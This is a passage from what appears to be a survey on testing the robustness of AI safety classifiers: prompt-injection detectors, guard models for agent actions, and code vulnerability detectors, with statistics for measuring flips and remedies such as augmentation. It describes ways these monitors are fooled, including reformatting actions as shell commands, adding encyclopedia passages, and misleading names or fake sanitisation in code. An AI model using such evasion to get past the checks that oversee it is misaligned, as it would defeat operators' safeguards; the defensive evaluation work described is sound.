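Calibration is a standard check on a detector's scores. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the inputs it scores at 0.8 are attacks. The calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual shares of attacks. For one detector of harmful instructions in documents, the error was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The test set had 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks, so the first figure mostly reflects the harmless documents.

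The second figure means that the attacks had an average score of about 0.09. That is less bad than it looks, because the threshold was 0.004 and the detector caught 47 of the 60 attacks. The figure also doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense. A detector that gave every input a score of 0.07, the share of attacks in this set, would be perfectly calibrated overall and have an error of 0.93 on the attacks. The low scores do matter to anyone who reads them as probabilities. With the common threshold of 0.5, the same detector would have missed at least four fifths of the attacks.

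AUC helps show whether changing a detector's threshold could reduce the number of attacks it misses. On documents with instructions that hijack the model's task, a general language model prompted to act as a detector missed 80.5% of the attacks. But its AUC was 0.909, and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so lowering its threshold would probably help. The specialised detector ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.424 on the same documents, which is worse than guessing. Even with its threshold set on those documents to give a 1% false-positive rate, it missed 99% of the attacks.

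### Comparing pairs and resampling seeds

Comparing each variant with its own seed makes the results more precise. Let $D_i$ be 1 if a transformation corrects the verdict on seed $i$, −1 if it spoils it, and 0 if it changes nothing. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average difference $\bar D$ in paired data as

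$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D_i-\bar D)^2}$$

The first transformation in the example lowered recall from 95% to 91%, with five losses and one correction. The paired standard error of this drop is 2.4 points. Treating the seeds and variants as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 3.6 points, and reducing that to 2.4 would take more than twice as many seeds.

Having several variants of each seed also makes it easy to claim too much precision. The 285 variants of the caught seeds in the example are not 285 independent tests, because a seed that fails in one form is more likely to fail in another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a correction that depends on how closely results within a group are related. If they are unrelated, every item counts in full, and if they are always the same, each group counts as a single item. For the 9.5% miss rate,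 the standard error is 1.7 percentage points in the first case and 3.0 in the second. If 14 of the 20 failing seeds fail in one form, five in two and one in all three, it is about 2.1 points.

The bootstrap, a method based on resampling the data, handles this for any of the measures:

1. Draw $n$ seeds at random from the suite, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
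2. Include all the variants of each seed drawn, and recompute the measure.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this procedure. If the seeds themselves come in groups, the developer should resample the groups. Demirkiran and Ernstberger, for example, resampled whole agent runs because the actions within a run share a history.

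*evalci* also corrects for multiple comparisons. A developer who tests 20 transformations at a 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if none of them has any effect.

### Small counts

The bootstrap fails when every result is the same. If a classifier misses all four variants, every resample also shows 100% misses, and the interval has zero width. The usual normal approximation has the same fault. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the approximation's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items.

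An exact interval, also called a Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids this by including every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the count. When all $n$ variants fail, the 95% interval runs from $0.025^{1/n}$ to 1, and when none fail, it runs from 0 to $1-0.025^{1/n}$. Four misses in four therefore give an interval of 40% to 100%, and no misses in 44 give 0% to 8%. (Fetterman's PowerShell results include both counts.)

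*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) prefers exact intervals because their coverage is guaranteed even when a count is close to zero or the maximum. Bowyer and colleagues consider them wider than necessary and recommend either Wilson's approximate interval or a Bayesian one. For four misses in four, the lower bound is about 51% with Wilson's interval and 48% with the Bayesian one, compared with 40% for the exact interval. For no misses in 44, the upper bound is about 8% with all three. The choice makes little difference here, since four variants are too few for a precise estimate under any method.

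All three methods assume that the results are independent. If the 44 variants came from only 15 seeds, and the variants of a seed always passed or failed together, the exact upper limit would be 22%.

### Repeated runs

A result of "no significant change" may mean only that the suite was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's tendencies, such as whether it seeks more resources than its task needs. It used 30 questions with six paraphrases each and resampled whole questions. The smallest change that such a test detects 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, is 2.8 standard errors. For the first transformation in the example, that is about 7 points, so the suite could easily miss a real drop of 4 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many seeds.

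Kaplan also checked the 95% intervals by asking each model every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of answers is zero, so about 5% of the intervals should exclude zero by chance. For the questions about resources, 2 of 40 intervals did. A developer can run the same check on any classifier whose output varies between runs.

These intervals describe one trained classifier and don't cover variation between training runs. A classifier from another run on the same data can behave quite differently, as McCoy's 100 classifiers did. To compare two training methods, a developer has to train several classifiers with each method and treat every classifier as one observation. If worst-case accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of at least 2.9 points, however many seeds and variants the suite contains.

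## What the tests have found in safety filters and code classifiers

Guard models for AI agents are convenient to test this way, because an agent can often take the same action through several interfaces and a program can translate exactly between them. Demirkiran and Ernstberger took actions from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo (1,220 actions, 352 of them unsafe), an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. In AgentHarm (718 actions, 512 unsafe), the user asks for something harmful. Each test item contains the user's request, the agent's work so far and the action it proposes next. They rewrote only the proposed action, so every variant could keep the benchmark's label.

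### One action in four forms

In the original JSON form, an action names a tool, such as one for reserving a hotel, and lists its arguments. The Python and shell forms write the same call as a line of code or a command and pass it to a general tool that runs it. For the prose form, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote a sentence that describes the action and repeats every argument exactly.

The study covers eleven guards, counting Gemini 3.8 Flash twice because it was also tested without the user's request. Five are specialised guards with 4 to 8 billion weights. The others are general-purpose models prompted to act as guards. The table gives the AgentDojo results, leaving out the second Gemini run. The last three columns show changes from the JSON form, in percentage points.

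| Guard | False-positive rate, JSON | False positives, Python | False positives, shell | Recall, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| StepGuard (specialised) | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
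| TS-Guard (specialised) | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| ShieldAgent (specialised) | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| AgentDoG (specialised) | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| Safiron (specialised) | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |

The shell form raised the false positive rates of four of the five specialised guards by 21 to 47 points. The rates for StepGuard and the general-purpose models barely changed. Across both benchmarks, the Python and shell forms changed each error rate of the two frontier models, Gemini and Claude, by at most 3.4 points.

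Nearly all the new errors were false alarms. Under the shell form, TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of the 868 harmless actions and newly missed 3 of the 352 unsafe ones. An attacker would gain almost nothing by switching to shell commands, but the guard would block more than a quarter of the harmless actions of a coding agent that works in the shell. The shell form raised the false-positive rate by 37.8 points even on ASB, the benchmark TS-Guard comes from, so unfamiliar data don't explain the false alarms. The shell form also moved TS-Guard from fifth to last of eight guards on AgentHarm.

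TS-Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of harmless actions it lets through, fell from 0.903 to 0.829. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that the guard became worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. They may be right, but a threshold that is too low for shell commands could produce a similar drop, and we can't tell from the guard's verdicts alone which explanation is correct.

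The prose form had the smallest effects, even though a sentence looks less like JSON than a shell command does. TS-Guard's flip rate, after subtracting the placebo's, was 2.2% for prose and 15.6% for shell. The other specialised guards couldn't process prose because they need a structured tool call as input.

Because a program produced the Python and shell forms, another program can undo them. A parser of about forty lines restores the JSON before the guard receives it, and the shift disappears. The parser works only for these renderings. Real agents write scripts with variables, loops and chained commands, which often don't correspond to any single tool call. The test also used only one style of Python and one of shell, with invented wrapper tools, and ran each guard once per form.

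### Removing the agent's rationale

The agent writes a short rationale before each action, and the benchmark includes it in the guard's input. Deleting the rationales changed the verdicts of most guards, but in different directions. Claude's false-positive rate on AgentDojo fell by 3.2 points with no loss of recall, apparently because the rationales there repeat the attacker's planted instruction. The rate rose by 11.9 points for AgentDoG, 5.0 for Nemotron and 3.6 for Llama. StepGuard hardly changed.

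Deleting the rationale lowered Gemini's recall on AgentHarm by 4.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 8.4) when Gemini couldn't see the user's request, but didn't lower it when Gemini could. So Gemini seems to infer intent from the rationale when it can't see the request. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran this control only on Gemini, so we don't know whether the specialised guards do the same.

These flips are harder to count as errors than the ones from the shell form, because a rationale can contain real evidence about an action's purpose. Without the rationale, a careful person might also judge some actions differently.

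### Harmless documents around a request

In the Wikipedia test described earlier, She and colleagues added five passages to each query. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard (Meta's fine-tuned safety classifier) and two general-purpose OpenAI models (GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B) with the same guard prompt.

For harmful queries, the flip rate ranged from 3% to 24% and averaged 10.9%, as reported earlier. The share of harmful queries that the guards missed rose by about 7 percentage points on average, and Llama Guard 4 alone accounted for about half of that rise. Both GPT-oss models flipped less often than any Llama Guard.

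Adding one passage caused most of the flips, and raising the number to ten added few. For Llama Guard 4, though, the share of flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips, fewer than relevant passages did in three of the guards but more in Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4.

The team also tested 1,569 safe queries from benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous. About 14% of these verdicts flipped, but only a third of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. The added passages therefore made "safe" verdicts more common for both kinds of query, which meant more missed harmful queries and fewer false positives. In a test with only safe queries, the passages would have looked like an improvement.

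Guards that judge a chatbot's response instead of the user's query flipped their verdicts 8.4% of the time. In a hand-labelled sample of 150 of these flips, 64% went from right to wrong. The stability ranking also differed from the one for queries. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable guard on queries and the least stable on responses, where it flipped about 15% of its verdicts. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable of the three Llama Guards on queries and the most stable on responses. A developer who uses one guard for both jobs should test it separately on each.

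These flip rates have no placebo rate subtracted. The guards ran at temperature 0, which removes most but not always all of the randomness in a model's output. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found a hosted copy of GPT-oss-120B so noisy at the same setting that they reported only its placebo results.

### Does added context preserve the label?

She and colleagues treat any flip as a failure of robustness, which assumes that harmless passages never change the correct label. This assumption is easy to defend for harmful queries, because a request for help with a poisoning is still harmful with an encyclopedia article attached. They limit the requirement to general-purpose guards that judge the request itself. Flips caused by random passages are especially hard to excuse, because unrelated text contains no information about the request.

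The assumption is less likely to hold for ambiguous queries. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a program, and a passage about operating systems would make that clear to a reader who had misunderstood. So some of the corrections on safe queries may come from useful information in the passages. Responses raise a different problem, because a guard given the source text might reasonably rate a summary of it as less dangerous than the same words without a source.

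Adding context therefore preserves the label if the operator has a written rule that only the request counts. Unlike converting JSON to a shell command, it doesn't preserve meaning, because it gives the guard more information. For ambiguous queries and for responses, someone should relabel the full input instead of copying the seed's label.

Where the system's design allows it, an operator can give the guard only the user's query, but the guard then can't detect malicious instructions hidden in the retrieved documents. Two attempts to make the guards ignore the documents helped only a little. More reasoning reduced GPT-oss-120B's flip rate by about 0.5 points on queries and 1.5 on responses. Telling the guards to disregard retrieved text lowered the flip rate on queries for three of the five guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct judgment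 to an incorrect one.

### Harmless prompts that resemble attacks

A prompt injection detector has to let through legitimate messages about prompt injection, such as a developer's request for a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to a model) that resists it. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how often seven detectors wrongly flag such messages.

They built a corpus of 35,000 prompts, about half of them attacks, and split it by seed family, keeping each source prompt together with all its paraphrases and disguised versions. They then added stress sets, including:

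- 1,472 harmless lookalikes. Of these, 872 came from public collections of prompts, filtered by topic, and the other 600 were written to be difficult.
- 405 attacks disguised with swapped letters, lookalike characters or invisible characters.
- 2,000 prompts about medicine, law, finance and computer code, half of them attacks.
- 1,998 restructured prompts. Shire and Kim took 333 lookalikes and 333 attacks and wrapped each in JSON, buried it in other text, or gave it a prefix resembling a system prompt.

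The main score on the held-out set is F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Shire and Kim trained the first three detectors in the table themselves. The word-count model uses only the words and word pairs in a prompt. The figures for DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3 are averages over five training runs. The other four are published detectors at their default settings, and the last two target unsafe prompts more broadly.

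| Detector | Held-out F1 | Lookalikes flagged | Disguised attacks caught | Restructured lookalikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-count model | 0.966 | 40.9% | 96.5% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 98.8% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% | 98.7% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI | 0.904 | 21.6% | 90.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.539 | 15.2% | 32.4% | 33.2% |
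| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | 18.0% | 48.4% | 22.2% |

DeBERTa-v3 had the best held-out score and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the held-out set. But it flagged 31.4% of the lookalikes from public collections and 48.1% of the specially written ones. Labelling errors can't explain much of this difference, because two people who labelled a sample of 200 lookalikes agreed on 199, and the first judged 197 harmless. Splitting by seed family is worth doing, but it did not expose this weakness.

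Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. When the threshold had to keep F1 at 0.95 or above, DeBERTa-v3's lowest false-positive rate on the public lookalikes averaged 22.6%. In the one training run for which Shire and Kim describe the scores, about a third of all lookalikes scored above 0.9, far from the threshold.

Instruction-like wording seems to be a major cause. DeBERTa-v3 flagged 59.1% of the public lookalikes that contained phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the rest. Even a simple list of suspicious patterns, which caught only 3.5% of the held-out attacks, flagged 22.9% of the lookalikes.

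The training data may also contribute. GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless prompt in the corpus, while about half the attacks seem to have kept their original wording. A detector could have learned to associate unpolished writing with attacks, and many public lookalikes are unpolished. This can't be the whole cause, because DistilBERT flagged only 0.2% of harmless medical questions and 1.0% of harmless finance questions, which came from other public collections.

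The results for disguised attacks are limited evidence of robustness, because the training data contained the same three kinds of disguise and the stress set contains no harmless disguised prompts. A detector that treated every disguised prompt as an attack, much as Akhi's did with encoded text, would have caught all 405 disguised attacks.

Shire and Kim trained three detectors and found that restructuring the lookalikes roughly doubled the detectors' false-positive rate. They caution that the prefix resembling a system prompt could change the correct label in borderline cases.

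The average hid opposite failures on specialised subjects. DistilBERT caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in the language of computer code, but raised few false alarms. On legal text it caught nearly all the attacks but also flagged 25.4% of harmless passages, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points between training runs.

PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B flagged the fewest unmodified lookalikes, but they caught only 37% and 42% of the unmodified held-out attacks. Some of their apparent advantage comes from flagging fewer inputs of any kind.

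Lookalikes are rare in most traffic, so these rates don't predict how often a deployed detector would interrupt its users. But even the 1.2% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts can be a burden, because if one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, only about 7% of DeBERTa-v3's alarms would be correct.

Adding 419 specially written lookalikes to the training data cut DeBERTa-v3's false positive rate from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public lookalikes.

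### Vulnerable functions and their patches

The harmless code most similar to a vulnerable function is the same function after a developer has fixed it. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five open models with about 7 to 8 billion weights on two datasets of C and C++ functions. Both datasets contained the same vulnerable functions, but one added their patched versions and the other added unrelated normal functions. For each dataset, they trained one version of every model to answer directly and another to write out its reasoning first.

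The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B after training with unrelated normal functions. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

| Training | Non-vulnerable test functions | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Unrelated | 84.4% | 22.8% | 83.7% |
| Direct answers | Patched | 97.5% | 94.4% | 72.7% |
| With reasoning | Unrelated | 61.2% | 26.7% | 67.4% |
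| With reasoning | Patched | 63.4% | 59.7% | 60.9% |

The direct classifier flagged nearly every function in the patched test, fixed or not. Its F1 was 72.7%, about what it would have scored by labelling everything "vulnerable", given the mix of labels that these figures imply. Huang and colleagues call this failure the Semantic Trap. They think the classifier recognises code that resembles vulnerable code without identifying the flaw.

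The 94% may overstate the problem. The same classifier caught 84% of vulnerable functions in one test and 97% in the other, although both datasets draw on the same pool of vulnerable functions. If the team split the two datasets separately, many vulnerable functions in the patched test were also in the classifier's training data. The patched versions would then be near copies of functions the classifier was trained to label as vulnerable.

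Label errors are another limitation. Huang and colleagues chose their three source datasets partly because earlier work had found more than 50% of the labels to be accurate, a low threshold. Some functions labelled vulnerable were probably never vulnerable, in which case no classifier could distinguish them from their patched versions.

Training with reasoning reduced false positives on patched code, which Huang and colleagues count as partial mitigation, but recall fell by almost as much. Balanced accuracy on the patched test, calculated from their figures, is between 51% and 53% for all five models under both kinds of training, where guessing would give 50%. Reasoning made the classifiers flag less code but hardly better at telling a flaw from its fix. Training direct classifiers on the patched pairs raised balanced accuracy only to between 53% and 56%.

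Huang and colleagues then applied seven label-preserving transformations to the test functions:

- renaming parameters
- renaming the function
- inserting code that never runs
- adding comments
- adding spaces
- adding an unused function
- adding line breaks

F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the direct classifiers and mostly by 1.1 points or less for those trained with reasoning.

Part of that difference is a floor effect, because a classifier already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. The small drops are more meaningful on the test with unrelated functions, where balanced accuracy with reasoning was between 62% and 69%. The drop in F1 also doesn't show how many verdicts flipped or in which direction. All seven edits are simple and synthetic, and the larger reorganisations that Zhu's team mined from real commits might have reduced performance more.

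### Accuracy and robustness in code models

In *SoK*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 149 papers on AI for code and ran their own test of seven vulnerability detectors. Six were general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. The seventh was UniXcoder, a much smaller code model that they had fine-tuned on the BigVul dataset. They tested all seven on functions from BigVul, which gave UniXcoder an advantage on unaltered code. Its F1 was about 0.85, compared with 0.61 to 0.66 for the others.

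They then applied six kinds of edit that left the correct label unchanged. Misleading names and fake sanitisation (code that only appears to make an input safe) worked against every model, usually pushing the verdict in the direction the attacker wanted. The average relative change in accuracy was about 4% for GPT-4o, 6% for UniXcoder, and 19% for both Gemini and Llama 4. UniXcoder, a fine-tuned specialist, was the most accurate model and one of the two most robust.

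Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on unaltered code correlates little with robustness, but they tested too few models to establish this firmly. With seven data points, a measured correlation of zero has a 95% interval of roughly −0.75 to 0.75, and six of the seven models had nearly the same F1. GPT-4o's good robustness result is also partly a floor effect, because its accuracy was already low on the functions used for one of the edits. Still, UniXcoder and GPT-4o had very different accuracies and similar robustness, while GPT-4o and Gemini had similar accuracies and very different robustness. Accuracy would therefore have been a poor guide for a developer choosing a robust model among these three.

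Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested six models in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*. Of the vulnerabilities a model detected in unaltered code, the share it also detected in every variant was 56% for GPT-5-mini and no more than 13% for each of the other five models.

### Which classifiers failed, and in which direction

Specialised classifiers did worse than general-purpose models in several of these comparisons. The shell form disrupted four specialised guards and no general-purpose ones, Wikipedia passages flipped more query verdicts in Llama Guard than in GPT-oss, and Foundation-Sec missed rewritten PowerShell scripts that Llama detected. These results are a reason to test specialised classifiers carefully, but specialisation is a poor predictor of how a classifier will do. StepGuard and UniXcoder are specialised and held up well, while the general-purpose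 GPT-oss-20B was the least stable guard on responses.

General-purpose models seem to give stable verdicts mainly on tasks they already do well. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a balanced accuracy of 98% on AgentDojo, and none of its verdicts changed under the Python or shell form. The general-purpose models in the study by Wu and colleagues had an F1 below 0.7 on vulnerable code, and some lost nearly a fifth of their accuracy. This makes sense if a strong classifier's scores are mostly far from the threshold. Qwen 3.8 27B fits the pattern less well, since it flagged 35% of harmless AgentDojo actions and its verdicts still barely changed under the shell form.

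Shell commands and attack-like vocabulary mostly caused false positives, whereas encyclopedia passages and respelled PowerShell commands caused misses, so a developer can't safely guess which error a new form will produce. The classifiers may have learned to associate particular surface forms with particular labels, which would explain most of these results. For example, shell commands and phrases such as "system prompt" may appear mainly in examples of attacks, and encyclopedia prose mainly in harmless text. None of the studies searched the training data to check this.

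### What else could explain the differences

Size may also explain some of the difference between specialised and general-purpose guards. The specialised agent guards have at most 8 billion weights, while the smallest general-purpose model with a stated size has 27 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, because StepGuard has only 4 billion weights and was stable. Training on JSON can't be either, since both StepGuard and TS-Guard were trained on it. StepGuard's training data included different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to judge what an action does. However, Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify which property matters.

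The guards also differ in input format. TS-Guard and the general-purpose models receive the action as text, while StepGuard, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron receive the tool and its arguments as a structured record. Each format includes a guard that held steady and at least one that didn't, so format alone doesn't explain the difference.

Weak baselines are a bigger problem for the claim that four of five specialised guards failed. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron normally judge whole runs or plans, and the study had to adapt them to judge single actions. Their balanced accuracy on unaltered AgentDojo actions was 0.69, 0.76 and 0.57, respectively. The results show that these three guards are unstable in this setup, but they may perform better on the inputs they were designed for. Only TS-Guard and StepGuard were built to judge single actions, and only one of them failed.

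None of these studies tested a fine-tuned classifier and its own parent model on the same variants, so they can't show how much of the weakness came from fine-tuning. Their results also can't be compared directly, because a 21-point rise in false positives, a 7-point drop in F1 and a 19% relative loss of accuracy measure different things, on tasks of very different difficulty. Most of the general-purpose guards in the agent tests are newer than the models that Wu and colleagues tested, so model age may explain some of the contrast between agent actions and vulnerable code. It can't explain all of it, because Llama 4 Maverick belongs to the same generation as the Llama 4 model in Wu and colleagues' comparison, and Maverick's error rates barely changed under the shell form.

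## Whether training on variants removes the weakness

When a suite exposes a weakness in a classifier, the natural response is to train the classifier on the kind of input it got wrong. When Shire and Kim did this with attack-like harmless prompts, false alarms almost disappeared on similar prompts but hardly changed on the public lookalikes. Most other attempts have also helped a lot with the kind of variant used in training and much less with other kinds.

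### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, which adds variants to the training data:

1. Take a training example $x$ with label $y$ and apply a transformation $T$ whose precondition it meets.
2. Check the variant as for a test suite.
3. Add $T(x)$ to the training set with the label $y$, and keep the original. After a label-changing edit, add it with the new label.
4. Fine-tune as usual.

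Augmentation needs no change to the training code, but it only covers transformations that someone has thought of and can apply. The developer also has to transform examples of both classes, or the classifier may learn to flag the form itself, as Akhi's detector did with encoded text.

Consistency training instead penalises disagreement between a seed and its variant. If $p(x)$ is the classifier's list of label probabilities for $x$, training minimises

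$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,D\big(p(x),\,p(T(x))\big)$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ is the usual loss on labelled examples, $D$ measures disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The pairs need no labels, so a developer can make them from ordinary traffic. For $D$, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, used the cross-entropy $-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(T(x))$. This is zero only when both predictions put all their probability on the same label, so it rewards confidence as well as agreement. Two identical 50:50 predictions still cost 0.69.

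A classifier that gives every input the same confident answer also brings $D$ to zero, so the loss still needs the labelled term. Even with that term, consistency training can't fix the error when the classifier gets every form of an input wrong. If some of the pairs aren't equivalent, the classifier also learns the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Input normalisation leaves the classifier alone and converts each input to a standard form first. Let $N$ be the converting program. If $N(T(x)) = N(x)$ for every input that meets the precondition, then

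$$f(N(T(x))) = f(N(x))$$

and the transformation can't cause a flip, whatever the classifier has learned. The parser that restores JSON from shell commands works this way. For PowerShell, a program that expands aliases and restores the documented capitalisation would cover the changes behind 13 of Foundation-Sec's 19 misses. It wouldn't cover the four in which the script assembles the command while running.

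No normaliser can turn all equivalent programs into the same text, because that would require deciding whether any two programs behave the same way, which is impossible in general. Ordinary prose has no standard form. A normaliser can also destroy evidence. For example, lowercasing a whole script ruins any base64 in it. It must also interpret the input exactly as the receiving system does, or an attacker can exploit the difference.

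### What theory guarantees for a known list

If the developer knows the transformations in advance, learning theory offers a real guarantee for training on them. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, look for the classifier $h$ whose error on its worst transformation is smallest:

$$\min_h \max_T \; P\big(h(T(x)) \neq y\big)$$

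The training rule is to pick the classifier with the lowest worst-transformation error on the training set. For a list of $K$ transformations, the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, with probability $1-\delta$, is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log K + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

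The margin of error depends on the number of transformations only through its logarithm, because the developer can make all $K$ versions from the same example. For one fixed classifier, the chance that at least one of $K$ measured error rates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $K$ times the bound that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single rate. With 2,000 seeds, going from one transformation to 12 increases the margin only from 3.0 to 3.9 points.

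This guarantee covers only the listed transformations, and for a network with billions of weights, $d$ is so large that the formula gives no usable number. The guarantee also applies only if the transformation is fixed before anyone sees the input. If each of 12 transformations has an error rate of 2%, an attacker who picks the best one for each input could succeed on up to 24% of inputs.

Ordinary augmentation minimises the average error over transformations, so it doesn't follow the training rule. This makes no difference if some classifier gets every variant right. If none does, augmentation can favour a classifier with a higher worst error. For example, if one classifier has errors of 2%, 2%, 2% and 30% on four transformations and another has 10% on each, augmentation favours the first because its average is 9%, although its worst error is three times as high. Montasser and colleagues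 give an algorithm that repeatedly retrains the classifier, with more weight on the transformations where its error is currently highest. For 12 transformations and an $\varepsilon$ of 5 points, their formula gives about 8,000 rounds of training, so a developer would have to settle for adjusting the weights within one run.

Minimising the worst error can fail to reward a classifier for doing well on most transformations. If every classifier has 49% error on one of three transformations, a classifier with errors of 1%, 1% and 49% counts as no better than one with 49% on all three. Montasser and colleagues suggest maximising the number of transformations with low error when the developer isn't sure which ones a classifier can handle.

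Augmentation can also make a classifier worse. *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* (Shao, Montasser and Blum, 2022) gives an example with photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, where the only available rules judge a bird by its background. One labelled photograph is enough to identify the right rule. If the developer adds copies with the backgrounds swapped, each rule is right on half of the photographs, so training accuracy can't be used to choose between them. A fine-tuned language model can usually represent better rules than these, so the danger is greater for small classifiers.

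Some theory of augmentation needs a stronger assumption. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019) assumes that transformed inputs have approximately the same distribution as the originals. That may be reasonable for mirror images of photographs, but not for prompts encoded in base64 when the original training set contains no base64.

### Train on one transformation, test on another

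Theory is nearly silent about transformations missing from the list, so the question is an empirical one. The best-known test comes from Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. Earlier studies had found that augmentation restored lost accuracy, but they had used the same or closely related transformations for training and testing. Risse and Böhme separated the two:

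1. Train a classifier on unaltered functions and test it on unaltered functions.
2. Rewrite the test functions with one transformation and test the same classifier again.
3. Rewrite the training functions with that transformation, train a new classifier, and test it on the rewritten test functions.
4. Test the new classifier on functions rewritten with each of the other transformations.
5. Repeat for every transformation and average the results.

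They used 11 transformations. Five rename the parameters, reorder the parameters, rename the function, move the function's body into a separate function, or remove comments. Another five insert code that never runs, a comment, white space, a call to an extra function, or code from the training set as a comment. The last picks one of these ten at random for each function.

The six classifiers were fine-tuned versions of UniXcoder, CoTexT, VulBERTa, PLBart, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which were among the leading code models at the time. One dataset, from the CodeXGLUE benchmark, has 26,400 C functions. The other, VulDeePecker, has 61,600 samples of C and C++. The table shows the average change, in points, from the score on unaltered code.

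| Functions rewritten | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test only | −2.5 | −4.3 |
| Training and test, same transformation | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Training and test, different transformations | −3.2 | −5.9 |

When the training and test data were transformed in the same way, augmentation restored an average of 69.0% of the lost performance on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on VulDeePecker. When the transformations differed, the classifiers did slightly worse on average than with no augmentation.

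Risse and Böhme report that the loss was 30.2% larger on CodeXGLUE and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker. These figures seem to be averages of each model's percentage change, which gives a lot of weight to models that lost little to begin with. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker more than tripled, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points, while GraphCodeBERT and VulBERTa lost slightly less than before. The average loss grew by just 0.7 points on one dataset and 1.6 on the other.

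The protocol is also harsher than normal practice. In the published algorithm, the rewritten functions replace the originals instead of being added to them, so the classifier never trains on unmodified code, which may explain some of the extra loss. Accuracy partly recovered when each training function received a random transformation from a mixture that excluded the one used for testing. But the mixture contained close relatives of the excluded transformation, such as other ways of inserting comments, so it's hard to know how much accuracy would recover on a transformation unlike any in training.

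*Detecting Overfitting of Machine Learning Techniques for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (Risse, 2023), a short earlier paper on three of the six models, reports a restoration of 59.8% and a further loss of 35.7%. These figures match the longer study's results for the same three models, so they don't count as a replication.

The benefit of training on label-changing pairs was just as narrow. Risse and Böhme trained classifiers on vulnerable functions and their patches, which raised average accuracy on such pairs from 43% to 60% but lowered it on the standard test from 66% to 56%. The drop appears larger in newer results from Huang and colleagues, where Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on the test with unrelated functions was 81% after training on unrelated functions but 51% after training on patched pairs.

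Later work on code also mostly finds augmentation unreliable. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, training on refactored code gave limited and inconsistent gains, although simple edits such as swapping two statements sometimes help. The old transformations still change the predictions of newer detectors. When *LLMxCPG* (2025) tested its detector with four of them, precision fell and recall rose on one dataset, so rewriting seems to have made the detector flag more code.

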